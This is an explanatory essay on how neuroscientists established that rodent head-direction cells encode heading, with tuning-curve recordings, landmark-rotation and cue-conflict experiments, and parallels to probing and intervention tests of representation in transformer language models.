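# The evidence that head-direction cells encode heading, and what would count as such evidence in a transformer

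## What it means to say a cell encodes heading

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire fastest when an animal's head points one way in the horizontal plane. It matters little where the animal stands or what it is doing. James Ranck discovered them in rats in 1984, and other researchers have since found them in mice and monkeys, with indirect signs of them in humans. Each cell has a preferred direction, the head direction at which it fires fastest. One cell's may be north, another's a little west of south, and across the population the preferred directions cover the whole circle. ("North" in these experiments is only a name for one side of the room. The cells do not appear to sense the earth's magnetic field.)

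Neuroscientists say that head-direction cells signal, encode or represent the animal's heading. In the first full description, *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) reported "a new cell type that signals the animal's head direction in its environment". In a later review, *Our sense of direction*, Cullen and Taube (2017) wrote that the cells encode the animal's "perceived directional heading". This is a slightly different claim, because an animal can be mistaken about which way it faces.

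To say that a cell encodes heading is to claim three things: its firing varies with head direction, other parts of the brain rely on that firing to keep track of head direction, and the firing can be wrong, as when the cells for north are active while the head points east. Recording a cell while the animal turns its head can establish only the first. The cell's oxygen consumption presumably varies with head direction too, and nobody supposes that oxygen consumption represents anything.

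### Why correlation leaves the content open

Suppose a rat is looking for food in a round enclosure with a white card on the north side of the wall, and one of its neurons fires whenever the rat faces north. When the rat faces north from the middle of the enclosure, it also faces the card. The neuron's firing therefore correlates with the head pointing north, with the card being straight ahead, with a large patch of white being in view, and with the rat facing whatever is behind the north side of the wall. Any of these could be the cell's content, meaning what its firing represents rather than merely correlates with.

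If the rat never left the middle of the floor, recordings could not show whether a cell fires when the rat faces north or when it faces the card. Elsewhere on the floor, the two directions can differ. A rat against the west wall has to turn 45 degrees east of north to face the middle of the card, and a rat against the east wall has to turn 45 degrees west of north. If a cell responded to the card, its preferred directions from different parts of the floor would converge on the card, whereas those of a head-direction cell would be parallel. The recorded cells have parallel preferred directions, and Muller, Ranck and Taube (1996), in *Head direction cells*, concluded from this that the card does not trigger them in the way a simple visual stimulus would. The cells could still be responding to a cue so distant that its direction is the same from everywhere on the floor, so experimenters had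 to move the card to exclude that possibility.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*. In their example, a researcher looks for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples but tests only a variety that is red when ripe. Neurons that respond to red will seem to represent ripeness. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone tests apples that stay green when ripe.

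Their mathematics carries over to the rat. Write s for head direction, r for the cell's firing, and n for the angle through which the rat would have to turn to face the card. H(s) is the uncertainty about head direction before anyone looks at the cell. I(s; r), the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the firing removes. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of the firing to head direction as

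I(s; r) / H(s),

which runs from 0 to 1. To find out whether the cell tracks head direction or only the card, one holds the card's angle fixed and computes

I(s; r | n) / H(s | n).

If a rat stays in the middle, the card's angle, n, completely determines its head direction, s, so H(s | n) is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the rat roams, the same card angle occurs with many head directions, and the ratio can be calculated. The converse test, called invariance, is whether the card's angle makes any further difference to the firing when head direction is held fixed. Both tests can rule out only the alternative variables that someone has measured.

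### Four directions that usually agree

The card is one of several things other than heading that a cell might encode, and some of the others are also directions. If a rat walks due east with its head turned to the left so that its nose points north-east, its direction of travel is east but its head direction is north-east. Its direction of gaze also depends on the position of its eyes, and can change while the head stays still. The bearing of the card depends on where the rat is. The card lies to the north-east from the western part of the enclosure and to the north-west from the eastern part. In the literature on these cells, "heading" ordinarily means head direction, much as a ship's heading is the direction its bow points and not its track over the water.

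When a rat trots after food, its head mostly points in the direction it is moving, so a cell that encodes direction of travel and a cell that encodes head direction would give similar recordings. Researchers can distinguish the two only when the rat moves in one direction while its head points in another. The cell might instead encode the angle of the neck. Muller and colleagues could rule this out by watching the animal, because a cell fires at roughly the same rate while the head points in a given direction, regardless of the body's position behind it.

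These distinctions matter in the brain as well as in philosophy. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* describes neurons near the head-direction system that fire when the animal is a particular distance from an object and in a particular direction from it. Cullen and Taube discuss gaze signals as one of the inputs that may keep the head-direction system up to date, which is compatible with the cells representing the direction of the head rather than of the eyes.

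### Recording a rat, reading a transformer

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Taube and colleagues implanted a bundle of ten fine wires in each rat's brain. Each wire was bare only at its tip, where it picked up spikes from nearby neurons. A cable connected the rat's head to the ceiling and left the rat free to run. Two small lights were mounted on the head, a red one above the nose and a green one eight centimetres behind it. An overhead camera located both lights sixty times a second, and the direction from the green light to the red gave the head direction. An eight-minute session produced 28,800 samples, each recording the rat's position, its head direction and a spike count.

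The experimenters threw in food pellets to make the hungry rats visit the whole floor. Afterwards they calculated each cell's firing rate at each head direction by dividing its number of spikes by the time the rat had spent facing that way. Without the division, if a rat faced north for most of the session, almost any cell would look like a cell for north. The plot of firing rate against head direction is called a tuning curve.

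According to Cullen and Taube, the head-direction signal begins in the brainstem and passes through the anterior thalamus to the postsubiculum, where Ranck found head-direction cells, and to other parts of the cortex.

The firing rate of a single cell is not enough to determine which way the head points. Half the cell's maximum rate is consistent with two head directions, one on each side of its preferred direction, and distinguishing them requires the firing rate of a second cell with a different preferred direction. "The cell encodes heading" is therefore shorthand for the claim that many cells together encode heading and this cell contributes.

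A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then reads the vectors, brings in information from other tokens, and adds its result to the vector at each position. An activation is the vector at one token after one layer. The network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the network at the activation, with earlier layers producing the vector and later layers using it. The activation corresponds loosely to the firing rates of a whole population of neurons at one moment. A large practical difference is that an experimenter can read every number in the activation exactly and overwrite any of them.

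Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, cite head-direction cells as a precedent because the cells are a well-studied case of many units together laying out a circular quantity as a ring. Some language models similarly arrange the days of the week in a circle. Decades of experiments have also tested whether the ring in head-direction cells is more than just correlated with heading.

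### Information, use and possible error

Neuroscientists constantly talk about representation but are unsure what counts as evidence for it, according to a survey by Favela and Machery that Pohl and colleagues cite. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) proposed four criteria: the activity corresponds to the thing represented, it helps to cause behaviour, no other activity plays the same causal role, and it serves a purpose that determines when it is mistaken. The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), reduces these to correlation, causal role and purpose. Harding, writing about language models, proposed information, use and misrepresentation. These two lists of three are similar enough to give three requirements for any claim that a state represents heading.

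The demand for information is that knowing the state should reduce uncertainty about head direction. Neuroscientists test this by training a decoder, a program that estimates head direction from the recorded firing. Harding calls the same device a probe. Researchers train a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations, then test it on new inputs. The better it predicts the property, the more information about that property the activations must carry. This demand is often too easy to meet. Baker and colleagues point out that neural activity is sure to correlate with many things it does not represent. In their example, an animal flees from dark shapes growing larger in its field of view. The activity behind its flight correlates most closely with the looming shape, yet the usual explanation of why the animal flees is that it registers danger.

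For information to be used, something downstream must depend on it. The usual evidence is behaviour, although Pohl and colleagues allow that other neural processes may use the information. In a clean test, according to Harding, the experimenter removes the information about one property from the activation, leaves every other property's information intact, and checks that performance worsens in the expected way. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children". If its activation has lost the information that the subject is singular, the model should no longer favour "is" over "are". A shift from "is" to "was" would show that the experimenter had damaged something else.

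The same standard applies to a rat. Without its head-direction cells, it should still walk but set off in wrong directions. Holding everything else constant is far harder in a brain, where many methods can only silence a whole group of neurons. In *Neural compass or epiphenomenon?*, van der Meer (2007) reviewed the few earlier attempts to connect the cells with spatial behaviour and judged their overall outcome inconclusive.

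Head-direction cells would also have trouble meeting the exclusivity criterion that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2021, because several brain regions contain such cells and no single region is obviously *the* representation of heading. It seems better to count the whole circuit as the representation, which Baker and colleagues allow when regions have similar activity and effects.

The least familiar of the demands is that error be possible. Baker and colleagues argue that nobody can say when a system represents something without being able to say when it misrepresents it. A map of a town can be inaccurate because it is supposed to match the town. Philosophers explain what a neuron's activity is supposed to match either by what natural selection or learning preserved that activity for, or by the goals that the animal's behaviour now serves.

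Information alone doesn't explain how a cell's signal could be wrong about heading. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which makes false information impossible. Mutual information allows for wrong readings because it is averaged over many occasions, but they show up only as a weaker correlation.

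Harding also offers a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a language model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher edits the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model now accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

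This demand is useful for head-direction cells because different contents imply different errors. Suppose someone moves the card a quarter of the way round the wall while the rat is away, and the cells' preferred directions turn with it. The cells are still right if they represent the bearing of the card, but they are all wrong by 90 degrees if they represent head direction relative to the room. In that case, a rat that relies on them should be off by the same angle when it heads for a goal that has not moved. The word "perceived" in Cullen and Taube's formulation obscures this kind of error. If the cells represented perceived heading, a disoriented rat's cells would be correct about what the rat perceives, and the account would leave out the mistake. It is simpler to say that the cells represent heading and that the rat's disorientation consists partly in their being wrong.

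Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves this demand out of a set of conditions that otherwise resembles Harding's. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, but Yetman replies that success and failure depend as much on how a system uses a representation as on whether it is accurate. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line up the compass backwards. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is correct only about the highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats Harding's criterion as redundant for its purposes, because a test of use already involves switching the internal state to a false value and observing the effect.

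These replies have some force on whether a state is a representation at all, but they do not help determine *what* it represents. Yetman's example of the highway map works only because most of the map is wrong, and we can call it wrong only after deciding that it is a map of Toronto.

Yetman's other complaint, which is more useful for the study of rats, is that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. A map of Toronto, by contrast, should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. By the same reasoning, a signal that guided a rat through one maze but played no part in its other behaviour would be a poor candidate for a representation of heading. Evidence that a rat uses a signal as a representation of heading therefore has to come from more than one kind of behaviour.

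## Tuning curves: the recordings of 1984 to 1990

On 15 January 1984, James Ranck tried to record from a rat's subiculum, a region beside the hippocampus, but the electrodes ended up in the neighbouring postsubiculum (Dudchenko, Wood and Smith, *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, 2019). There Ranck found the first head-direction cell, which fired over a range of about 90 degrees. Ranck found more in this rat and in others, and described them the same year in an abstract for the Society for Neuroscience.

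The first full papers did not appear until 1990. Taube (2025) explains in *The Discovery of Head Direction Cells* that Robert Muller, a colleague in the same Brooklyn laboratory, persuaded Ranck to wait until the group had built a video tracker that could follow two lights on the rat's head. A single light gives the head's position but not its direction, so researchers have to infer the direction from the rat's movement. Muller and colleagues later pointed out this weakness in a study of another brain region that had used one light and assumed the rats' heads pointed the way they were running. Researchers who make that assumption cannot tell a head-direction cell from a cell that encodes direction of travel.

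The tracker was still unfinished when Taube joined the laboratory in 1986. By then Ranck was thinking about space and manifolds and no longer did experiments, so Taube made the recordings, most of them in 1987.

### Sixty-one cells out of 239

The rats chased pellets in a grey cylinder 76 centimetres across and 51 high. A white card covered 100 degrees of the wall and was the only asymmetry the experimenters had introduced on purpose. A curtain hid the rest of the laboratory, four evenly spaced lamps lit the floor from above, and the experimenters laid fresh paper before every session.

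The laboratory had already used this arena to study place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir by a former postdoctoral researcher there, it was for many purposes a great improvement on earlier mazes. The arena also suits the study of directional cells, because a rat chasing scattered pellets crosses the same spot facing many different ways. When a rat runs down the arm of a maze, it mostly faces along the arm, so its location, direction of travel and head direction all change together.

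Taube and colleagues recorded 239 cells in 16 rats and classed 61 of them, about 26 percent, as head-direction cells. They sorted the cells by listening to each one's amplified spikes while watching the rat. Another 36 were "theta cells", which fired in bursts synchronized with a brain rhythm that occurs during walking and running. Most of the remaining 142 had no spatial pattern the researchers could hear, though the firing of two varied weakly with head direction.

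Taube and colleagues began using the tracker late in the project, and their quantitative results come from 24 of the last 25 well-isolated head-direction cells, which were recorded in seven rats. They excluded one cell because its preferred direction changed between sessions.

The 24 cells are those whose tuning was strong enough for a listener to notice, so they are not a random sample of the postsubiculum. A weakly tuned cell would probably have been counted among the other 142. Selecting cells this way is reasonable for describing a new cell type, but it reveals little about how much directional information the other cells carry.

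### What the curves looked like

As the head turned towards a cell's preferred direction, the firing rate rose steadily from almost zero to a peak, then fell just as steadily as the head turned past it. Firing was raised over a range of directions that averaged 83.4 degrees wide and varied from 57 to 118 degrees across cells. Some cells had two small peaks within this range, but none had a second range of raised firing elsewhere. The peak rate varied far more, from about 6 to 115 spikes per second, with a mean of 36. Cells with high and low peak rates occurred in the same rat.

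Taube and colleagues also divided each cell's peak firing rate by its background rate, which was the average well outside the range of headings where firing rose. The ratios ranged from about 10 to about 7,300, with a geometric mean of 83. The highest ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the lowest background rate, 0.003 spikes per second, amounts to roughly one spike in an eight-minute session. Some of the background was probably not neural, because the equipment sometimes counted the electrical jolt as a spike when the red light knocked against the cylinder wall.

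Two theta cells went through the same procedure, and their firing rates stayed within 8 percent of the mean at every head direction. This suggests that the tuning curves were not artifacts of the tracker or the analysis.

The preferred directions of the 24 cells showed no sign of clustering. Taube and colleagues tested this by treating each preferred direction as an arrow of length 1 and averaging the arrows. The average arrow had a length of 0.045, whereas it would have had a length of 1 if all the cells had preferred the same direction. This counts against the idea that the cells simply respond to having the white card straight ahead, because then they would all prefer the card's side of the cylinder, and many of them fired fastest when the rat faced blank grey wall.

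Neighbouring cells did not have similar preferred directions. Twice, one wire picked up two head-direction cells at once, and their preferred directions were 96 degrees apart in one pair and 150 degrees apart in the other. An experimenter testing whether the brain uses the signal therefore cannot knock out the cells for north by damaging one patch of tissue.

### Reading a heading from one cell

Since both flanks of the tuning curve looked straight, Taube and colleagues summarised each cell's curve as a triangle. They fitted a line to each flank by least squares and took the point where the lines crossed as the peak. The measured curves had rounder tops, partly because firing rates were averaged over bins 6 degrees wide, which blunts a sharp peak. If the flanks have slope S and the bins have width W, the measured peak falls short by SW/4 when the true peak lies in the middle of a bin and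 by SW/2 when it lies at the edge. Taube and colleagues used the value midway between these, 3SW/8, which averaged about 2 spikes per second and accounted for half of the gap between the fitted and observed peaks. They suspected that the green light wobbled as the rat moved, and that this explained some of the rest.

Their worked example is a cell with a preferred direction of 118.5 degrees, counting anticlockwise from the card's side of the cylinder. The base of its triangle runs from 63.5 to 164.6 degrees and its peak is 80.2 spikes per second. The left flank is 55.0 degrees long and the right flank 46.1, so, ignoring background firing, the rate f at head direction θ is

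f(θ) = 80.2 × (θ − 63.5) / 55.0, for θ from 63.5 to 118.5

f(θ) = 80.2 × (164.6 − θ) / 46.1, for θ from 118.5 to 164.6

and zero everywhere else. At 93 degrees this gives 43.0 spikes per second. At 140 degrees it gives 42.8. A rate of about 43 spikes per second therefore fits two head directions that are 47 degrees apart. When the cell is silent the uncertainty is far worse, because the head could be anywhere in the remaining 259 degrees.

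Suppose a second cell has a preferred direction of 160 degrees, a peak of 40 spikes per second and flanks 42 degrees long. It is silent at 93 degrees and fires at about 21 spikes per second at 140, so the two cells' firing rates together distinguish these headings.

No single cell could determine heading, whatever the shape of its tuning curve. Muller and colleagues mention that Blair and Sharp, whose recordings had rounder peaks, described the curves as Gaussians, or bell curves, which are as ambiguous as triangles. Any firing rate that changes smoothly around the circle has to return to its starting value, so every rate between its lowest and highest occurs at two or more headings.

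If each cell's firing is raised over a range of 83.4 degrees, it takes at least five evenly spaced cells to cover every direction, and at least nine to cover every direction with two or more cells. An animal would need many more, because spikes are few and irregular. A cell firing at 43 spikes per second produces about seven spikes in a sixth of a second. One spike more or less changes the estimated rate by 6 spikes per second, which shifts the estimated heading by about 4 degrees on the left flank of the example.

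Taube and colleagues noticed that some triangles were lopsided, with one flank up to 1.67 times as steep as the other, and suggested that such cells may signal which side of the preferred direction the head is on. But the example cell's triangle is lopsided too, and when the head is still, 43 spikes per second could mean a heading on either side. A lopsided curve could help only while the head is turning, when the rate climbs faster from one side than from the other.

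### Location, which the tracker measured

Taube and colleagues devoted most of their quantitative analysis to testing whether a cell's firing depended on the rat's location. They divided the floor into 12 sections of equal area, three rings cut into quarters, and plotted a separate tuning curve for each. This left only about 40 seconds of recording per section, so they widened the bins from 6 degrees to 18.

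In all 24 cells, the preferred direction seemed to vary only slightly from section to section. Taube and colleagues judged this from overlaid curves and gave no figure for the scatter. But if the preferred directions had all pointed toward the card, they would have differed by tens of degrees across the floor, which would have been easy to see.

A cell could keep the same preferred direction everywhere and still fire faster in some places than in others. This is hard to test because location and head direction are not independent near the wall. A rat with its head against the north wall cannot face south, because the wall is where its body would have to be. A cell that prefers south therefore doesn't fire there, and a map of firing by location alone would make it look as if the location were the reason. To avoid this problem, Taube and colleagues drew eight maps for each cell, one for each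 45-degree range of head direction, and compared locations only within a map. This is essentially the invariance test that Pohl and colleagues later described, with location as the rival variable.

Taube and colleagues had enough data to do this for 13 cells. One fired faster near one part of the wall. The rest showed at most small patches of higher or lower firing, some of which they could not explain and attributed to imperfections in their methods. They wrote that location "weakly modulates" the cells, which is a more careful claim than saying the cells fire independently of location.

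### Behaviour, trunk and tilt, judged by watching

The paper's other controls relied on someone listening to the spikes while watching the rat. From this, Taube and colleagues concluded that a cell fired just as fast at its preferred direction whether the rat was eating, grooming, rearing, walking, running or sitting still. This control tested whether the firing was tied to a particular action, a serious possibility in the postsubiculum because theta cells there do change their firing with what the rat is doing. The cells also kept firing for as long as the head stayed still, so they were not responding to turning.

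Observing the rat also ruled out trunk direction and neck angle as explanations for the firing. A cell fired at its maximum whether the rat bent its neck to bring its head into the preferred direction or turned its whole body while walking in a curve.

To test pitch (nose up or down) and roll (head tipped to one side), an experimenter picked up the rat and tilted it by as much as 90 degrees. Neither affected the firing, which rules out the possibility that the cells register the head's posture relative to gravity. The tracker could not have been used for this test, because its two lights move closer together in the overhead image as the nose goes up. Taube and colleagues discarded every sample in which the tilt exceeded about 52 degrees.

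A trained listener would easily hear a head-direction cell go from near silence to dozens of spikes per second, but might miss a drop of a fifth in its peak rate. Muller and colleagues reported in 1996 that most postsubicular cells fire more slowly when an experimenter turns the rat than when the rat turns itself, and that they may stop firing altogether if the experimenter holds the rat firmly. What the animal is doing therefore affects how fast the cells fire, even if it doesn't change their preferred directions.

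Running speed may have a similar effect, though the link is weak and could be due to chance. Taube and colleagues took each sixth of a second in which a rat's head stayed in the preferred direction and compared the cell's firing rate with the rat's speed. The correlation averaged 0.18 across the 24 cells, but ranged from −0.56 to +0.99 for individual cells. They reported the average as significant at the 5 percent level (t = 1.93 with 23 degrees of freedom), but it reaches that level only in a one-tailed test.

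If running speed does affect firing rate, a single cell is an even less reliable guide to heading, since a higher rate could mean that the head is closer to the preferred direction or that the rat is running faster. Comparing cells would still give the right heading, provided that speed raises all their rates in the same proportion.

The same sixths of a second showed how dependable the cells were. In 22 of the 24, the rate was similar each time the head reached the preferred direction. The other two sometimes fired a burst and sometimes hardly fired at all, for no reason that Taube and colleagues could find. They also noticed two cells that fired faster while the head was turning towards the preferred direction. (Later analyses found cells in the thalamus that fire slightly ahead of the head's movement.)

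### The same direction weeks later

A tuning curve from one eight-minute session might reflect something peculiar to that session, so Taube and colleagues recorded 20 cells in at least two standard sessions each. In 19 of the cells, the preferred direction shifted by 2.5 degrees on average, less than the width of a bin. They left out the twentieth cell, which was unstable. They followed six cells for more than a day and found no change in any of them, and they recorded one cell 11 times over 23 days with nearly constant results.

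A group at McGill University has since followed cells for longer. Skromne Carrasco, Viejo and Peyrache (2025) released recordings from the postsubiculum of freely moving mice, and their paper, *Months-long stability of the head-direction system*, came out in *Nature* in 2026. They used miniature microscopes mounted on the animals' heads, which detect the glow of active cells and let researchers find the same cell again weeks later.

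The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that head-direction cells kept the same preferred directions throughout four weeks in which mice explored a circular enclosure five days a week. The preferred directions also persisted, with some change, when the mice spent up to six weeks in other enclosures before returning. They shifted more when the mice visited four enclosures once a week each. A single visit to a new enclosure gave the cells new preferred directions, which they still had when the mice returned four weeks later.

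These results help to define "heading" as the direction of the animal's head relative to a reference direction. The cells use a different reference direction in each enclosure, unlike a magnetic compass, which points north everywhere. When the animal returns to an enclosure, the cells use the same reference direction as before.

Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that its methods had excluded cells that lost their response from one day to the next. The results therefore describe the cells that stayed tuned and may overstate how stable the whole population is. The 1990 figures have the same bias on a smaller scale, because Taube and colleagues excluded the one cell whose preferred direction had moved.

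Neuroscience News' *The Brain's Compass Keeps Memories Stable* includes the abstract of the McGill paper. In it, Skromne Carrasco and colleagues also report that subtle shifts in the coherence of the population, roughly how closely the cells' firing is coordinated, differed between enclosures and "encoded environment identity". If a reliable correlation is enough to count as encoding, head-direction cells encode much besides heading.

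### What had been shown by 1990

Taube and colleagues concluded that they had found a cell type that "signals the animal's head direction in its environment". They had good evidence that the firing carries information about head direction, and that location, behaviour, posture and tilt could not account for it. But a signal normally has a receiver, and their only evidence for one was anatomical. Earlier tracing studies had found that the postsubiculum sends fibres to the anterior thalamus and to the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. The fibres to the entorhinal cortex start in the upper layers of the postsubiculum, whereas 32 of the 35 head-direction cells whose depth Taube and colleagues could estimate lay in the lower layers.

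The rats also didn't have to know which way they were facing. They were chasing pellets, which a rat with no sense of direction could presumably do well. Almost thirty years later, Dudchenko and colleagues wrote that what the cells do for the animal "has not been determined".

The recordings also offered little chance to observe the cells signalling the wrong heading. The card stayed in one place, so head direction relative to the room and head direction relative to the card's side of the cylinder were always the same angle. Even the 23 days of stable firing cannot distinguish the two, because the card was in its usual position for every standard session. In the companion paper of the same year, the experimenters moved the card.

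## Moving the landmarks: cue rotation and cue conflict

Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, moved the white card to another part of the cylinder wall, usually while the rat was outside the cylinder. Each cell's preferred direction turned by nearly the same angle as the card. The cell's peak firing rate and the width and asymmetry of its tuning curve hardly changed. Landmark control, the degree to which preferred directions follow a visible cue when it moves, was almost complete.

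Neither the earth's magnetic field nor anything beyond the curtain had moved. Muller and colleagues therefore took the result to rule out a very distant cue, which could also have explained the parallel preferred directions.

After the card was moved, the cells were wrong by the angle of the card only if they represent direction relative to the room outside. The curtain hid that room, and the card was the only intended sign of direction. A rat that finds the card on the east side sees what it would have seen if the card had stayed put and someone had carried the rat in from a different side, so it is reasonable for the cells' preferred directions to turn with the card.

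### Taking the card away

When the experimenters removed the card, peak rates and tuning widths did not change, but the preferred directions of 8 of the 13 cells shifted by at least 24 degrees. Carrying the rat around the cylinder by hand lowered peak rates in 7 of 9 cells but left preferred directions and tuning widths unchanged.

Taube and colleagues concluded that the cells represent "more abstract information concerning the animal's spatial relationship with its environment" rather than simply responding to visual cues. They reasoned that the card anchors the cells' preferred directions, since these turn with it, but that directional firing can't be a response to seeing the card because it continues without the card.

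The second step is sound for the card but weaker for sensory cues in general. The cells might have relied on another cue, such as a sound from one side of the room or a mark on the wall. That could explain the five cells that shifted by less than 24 degrees. It fits the other eight badly, because a cue that stayed in place should have kept their preferred directions in place too. If those eight had switched to a remaining cue at a new, arbitrary angle, then a cell could fire at any angle to that cue, and the cue would be serving as an anchor, which is what Taube and colleagues said of the card.

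Self-motion cues are the most likely explanation for why the eight cells stayed sharply tuned for a whole session without the card. These cues are signals about the animal's own movement that come from the inner ear, the muscles, motor commands and the flow of the visual scene. An animal that starts with an estimate of its heading can update it by adding up its turns, a process known as path integration. The starting estimate may be arbitrary, which would explain why the preferred directions shifted while the cells stayed tuned.

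So "more abstract" is justified if it means that no single stimulus accounts for the firing. "Its environment" is vaguer, because the card, the cylinder and the room are all parts of the rat's environment, and the experimenters had just put them in conflict.

*Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex* (Sit and Goard, 2023) describes a stricter test for a simple visual response. Sit and Goard clamped a mouse's head inside a round chamber that floated on air, and turned the chamber around it. Of 3,179 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, which receives input from both the visual cortex and the anterior thalamus, 452 fired according to the chamber's orientation. To separate heading from vision, they then put identical cards on opposite sides of the chamber. A neuron that responds to the sight of a card should fire twice in each full turn, at orientations 180 degrees apart,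 and stop when the lights go out, while a neuron that signals heading should fire once per turn, in the light or in the dark. They also applied this test to the fibres entering the retrosplenial cortex, and found that those from the thalamus carried different information from those from the visual cortex.

Because the mouse's head was clamped, it pointed the same way in the room while the chamber turned, yet the cells signalled changing directions. When Sit and Goard instead turned the mouse inside a stationary chamber, many of the same cells had preferred directions similar to those they had when the chamber turned. These cells track the head's direction relative to the surroundings the mouse can see and touch, at least when it has little access to any others.

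### Darkness and the smell of the floor

Turning off the lights removes every visual cue at once. Muller and colleagues cite recordings in which cells in the rat's postsubiculum and anterior thalamus kept their preferred directions and peak rates for up to 16 minutes in the dark. In another part of the thalamus, the lateral dorsal nucleus, the directions held for only two or three minutes and then began to rotate. (These were the recordings made with only one light on the rat's head.)

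Sixteen minutes is a surprisingly long time for the cells to stay accurate by path integration alone. Path integration accumulates small errors, so without correction the direction the cells signal must gradually drift away from the direction in which the head points. Muller and colleagues suggested that something external but not visual was correcting the cells.

Smell can anchor the preferred directions of head-direction cells in mice. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded from the anterior thalamus of mice that go blind at about one month old. The cells were sharply tuned and stayed stable from one session to the next. Turning a visual cue by 90 degrees had no detectable effect on their preferred directions, whereas cells in sighted mice followed the cue. The researchers then took the blind mice out,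 turned the floor without cleaning it, and put them back. The preferred directions turned with the floor, about as reliably as those of sighted mice turn with a visual cue. Shaving the whiskers did not change the tuning.

In a further experiment they destroyed the smell receptors of blind mice. The next day far fewer cells met the standard for directional tuning. The cells' preferred directions had drifted but kept the same relations to one another. A tuning curve averages over a whole session, so a cell whose preferred direction wanders for ten minutes can look untuned even if it is sharply tuned at every moment. This is a reason to be careful with the same study's finding that sighted mice have many fewer head-direction cells in the dark.

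Mice blind from birth also had head-direction cells, though somewhat less precise ones. This makes the case for "more abstract information" stronger than it was in 1990. Cells in the same part of the brain do the same job whether the animal orients by sight or by smell, so what they have in common can hardly be a response to sights or to smells.

### Walls, rooms and a second source of direction

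The experimenters in 1990 also changed the shape of the enclosure. Preferred directions shifted by at least 48 degrees in 8 of 10 cells in a rectangle and in 3 of 8 cells in a square. According to Muller and colleagues, these enclosures had walls of the same height and colour as the cylinder, about the same floor area, and a white card covering about a quarter of the perimeter. A familiar card is evidently not enough to fix a cell's preferred direction across enclosures. By contrast, *Nucleus reuniens of the thalamus contains head direction cells* reports that none of ten cells in that region changed when the arena went from round to square, but ten cells are too few to establish a difference between brain regions.

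Changing an enclosure's shape makes it unfamiliar. In *Geometric Cues Influence Head Direction Cells Only Weakly in Nondisoriented Rats*, Knight, Hayman and colleagues (2011) tested whether rats take their direction from the shape itself. They built black enclosures in the form of a trapezoid, a long triangle and a teardrop. Each shape looked different in every orientation, so a rat could in principle use it to tell which way it was facing. Between trials the rat waited in an opaque box while the experimenters turned the enclosure and shuffled and washed the floor sheets.

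When any of the bare enclosures turned, the cells stayed aligned with the room outside, which the rats could not see. With a white card on the triangle's short wall, the cells turned readily with the enclosure, and with a grey card they turned part of the way. The bare triangle controlled the cells only if an experimenter had first spun the rat in its box, at about one turn per second for about a minute.

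The spinning matters because it disrupts path integration. A rat that has not been spun enters the curtained area with a sense of direction that it kept while being carried in a closed box. The rats in the 1990 work may have done the same. If so, the moved card conflicted with a sense of direction they already had.

Connected compartments also help separate the influence of local walls from that of the larger space. In *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers*, Smith, Wood and Dudchenko (2021) let rats explore four identical compartments opening off a bent corridor, each facing 60 degrees away from its neighbour. The cells' preferred directions stayed about the same in all four compartments, whereas they should have shifted by 60 degrees between neighbouring compartments if the walls had set them. In a single octagonal enclosure, however, a barrier that was the only cue to direction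 controlled the cells about as well as a cue card did. The same kind of structure can therefore anchor the cells in one setting and not in another, depending on what other information the rat has about direction.

### What a conflict can separate

Ordinarily, the landmarks indicate the same direction that the rat gets by adding up its own turns, so a cell that represented either would have the same tuning curve. To separate them, an experimenter rotates the landmarks by an angle c and measures how far the cell's preferred direction turns. If it turns by k × c, k is 1 when the landmarks fully control the preferred direction and 0 when the rat's existing sense of direction does.

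Goodridge and Taube (1995) ran such an experiment. They removed the card, waited for cases in which the preferred direction had shifted by more than 30 degrees, and then put the card back in its original place while the rat was in the cylinder. According to Muller and colleagues, the preferred direction usually jumped straight back, though the rat's self-motion cues did not indicate a turn. In *Weighted cue integration in the rodent head direction system* (2014), Knight, Piette and colleagues survey conflict experiments and report that the preferred direction returned to within 7 degrees of the original. They add that when the card was put back 90 degrees from its old position, the cells turned towards it but stopped about 40 degrees short, which makes k a little over a half.

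In the same year, Taube and Burton tested cue conflict by letting the rat walk between two enclosures. A runway led from the familiar cylinder to a rectangular box that the rat had never entered. On the first walk, the preferred directions stayed the same all the way. The rat had not yet learned any landmarks in the box, so it had presumably kept track of its direction by path integration. The experimenters then turned the card in the cylinder by 90 degrees, and the preferred directions turned with it to within about 20 degrees. When the rat next went through the runway into the box, they suddenly returned to their original values.

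One could say that moving the card made the cells misrepresent a direction common to both enclosures, and that the runway and box corrected the error. A common direction would explain why, on the first walk, the cells used the same reference direction in a box the rat had never seen. One could also say that the cells were right throughout, and represented direction relative to the card in the cylinder and relative to the walls in the box, but then the match on the first walk would be a coincidence. Finding out what the rat would have done with the shifted signal would take a navigation task.

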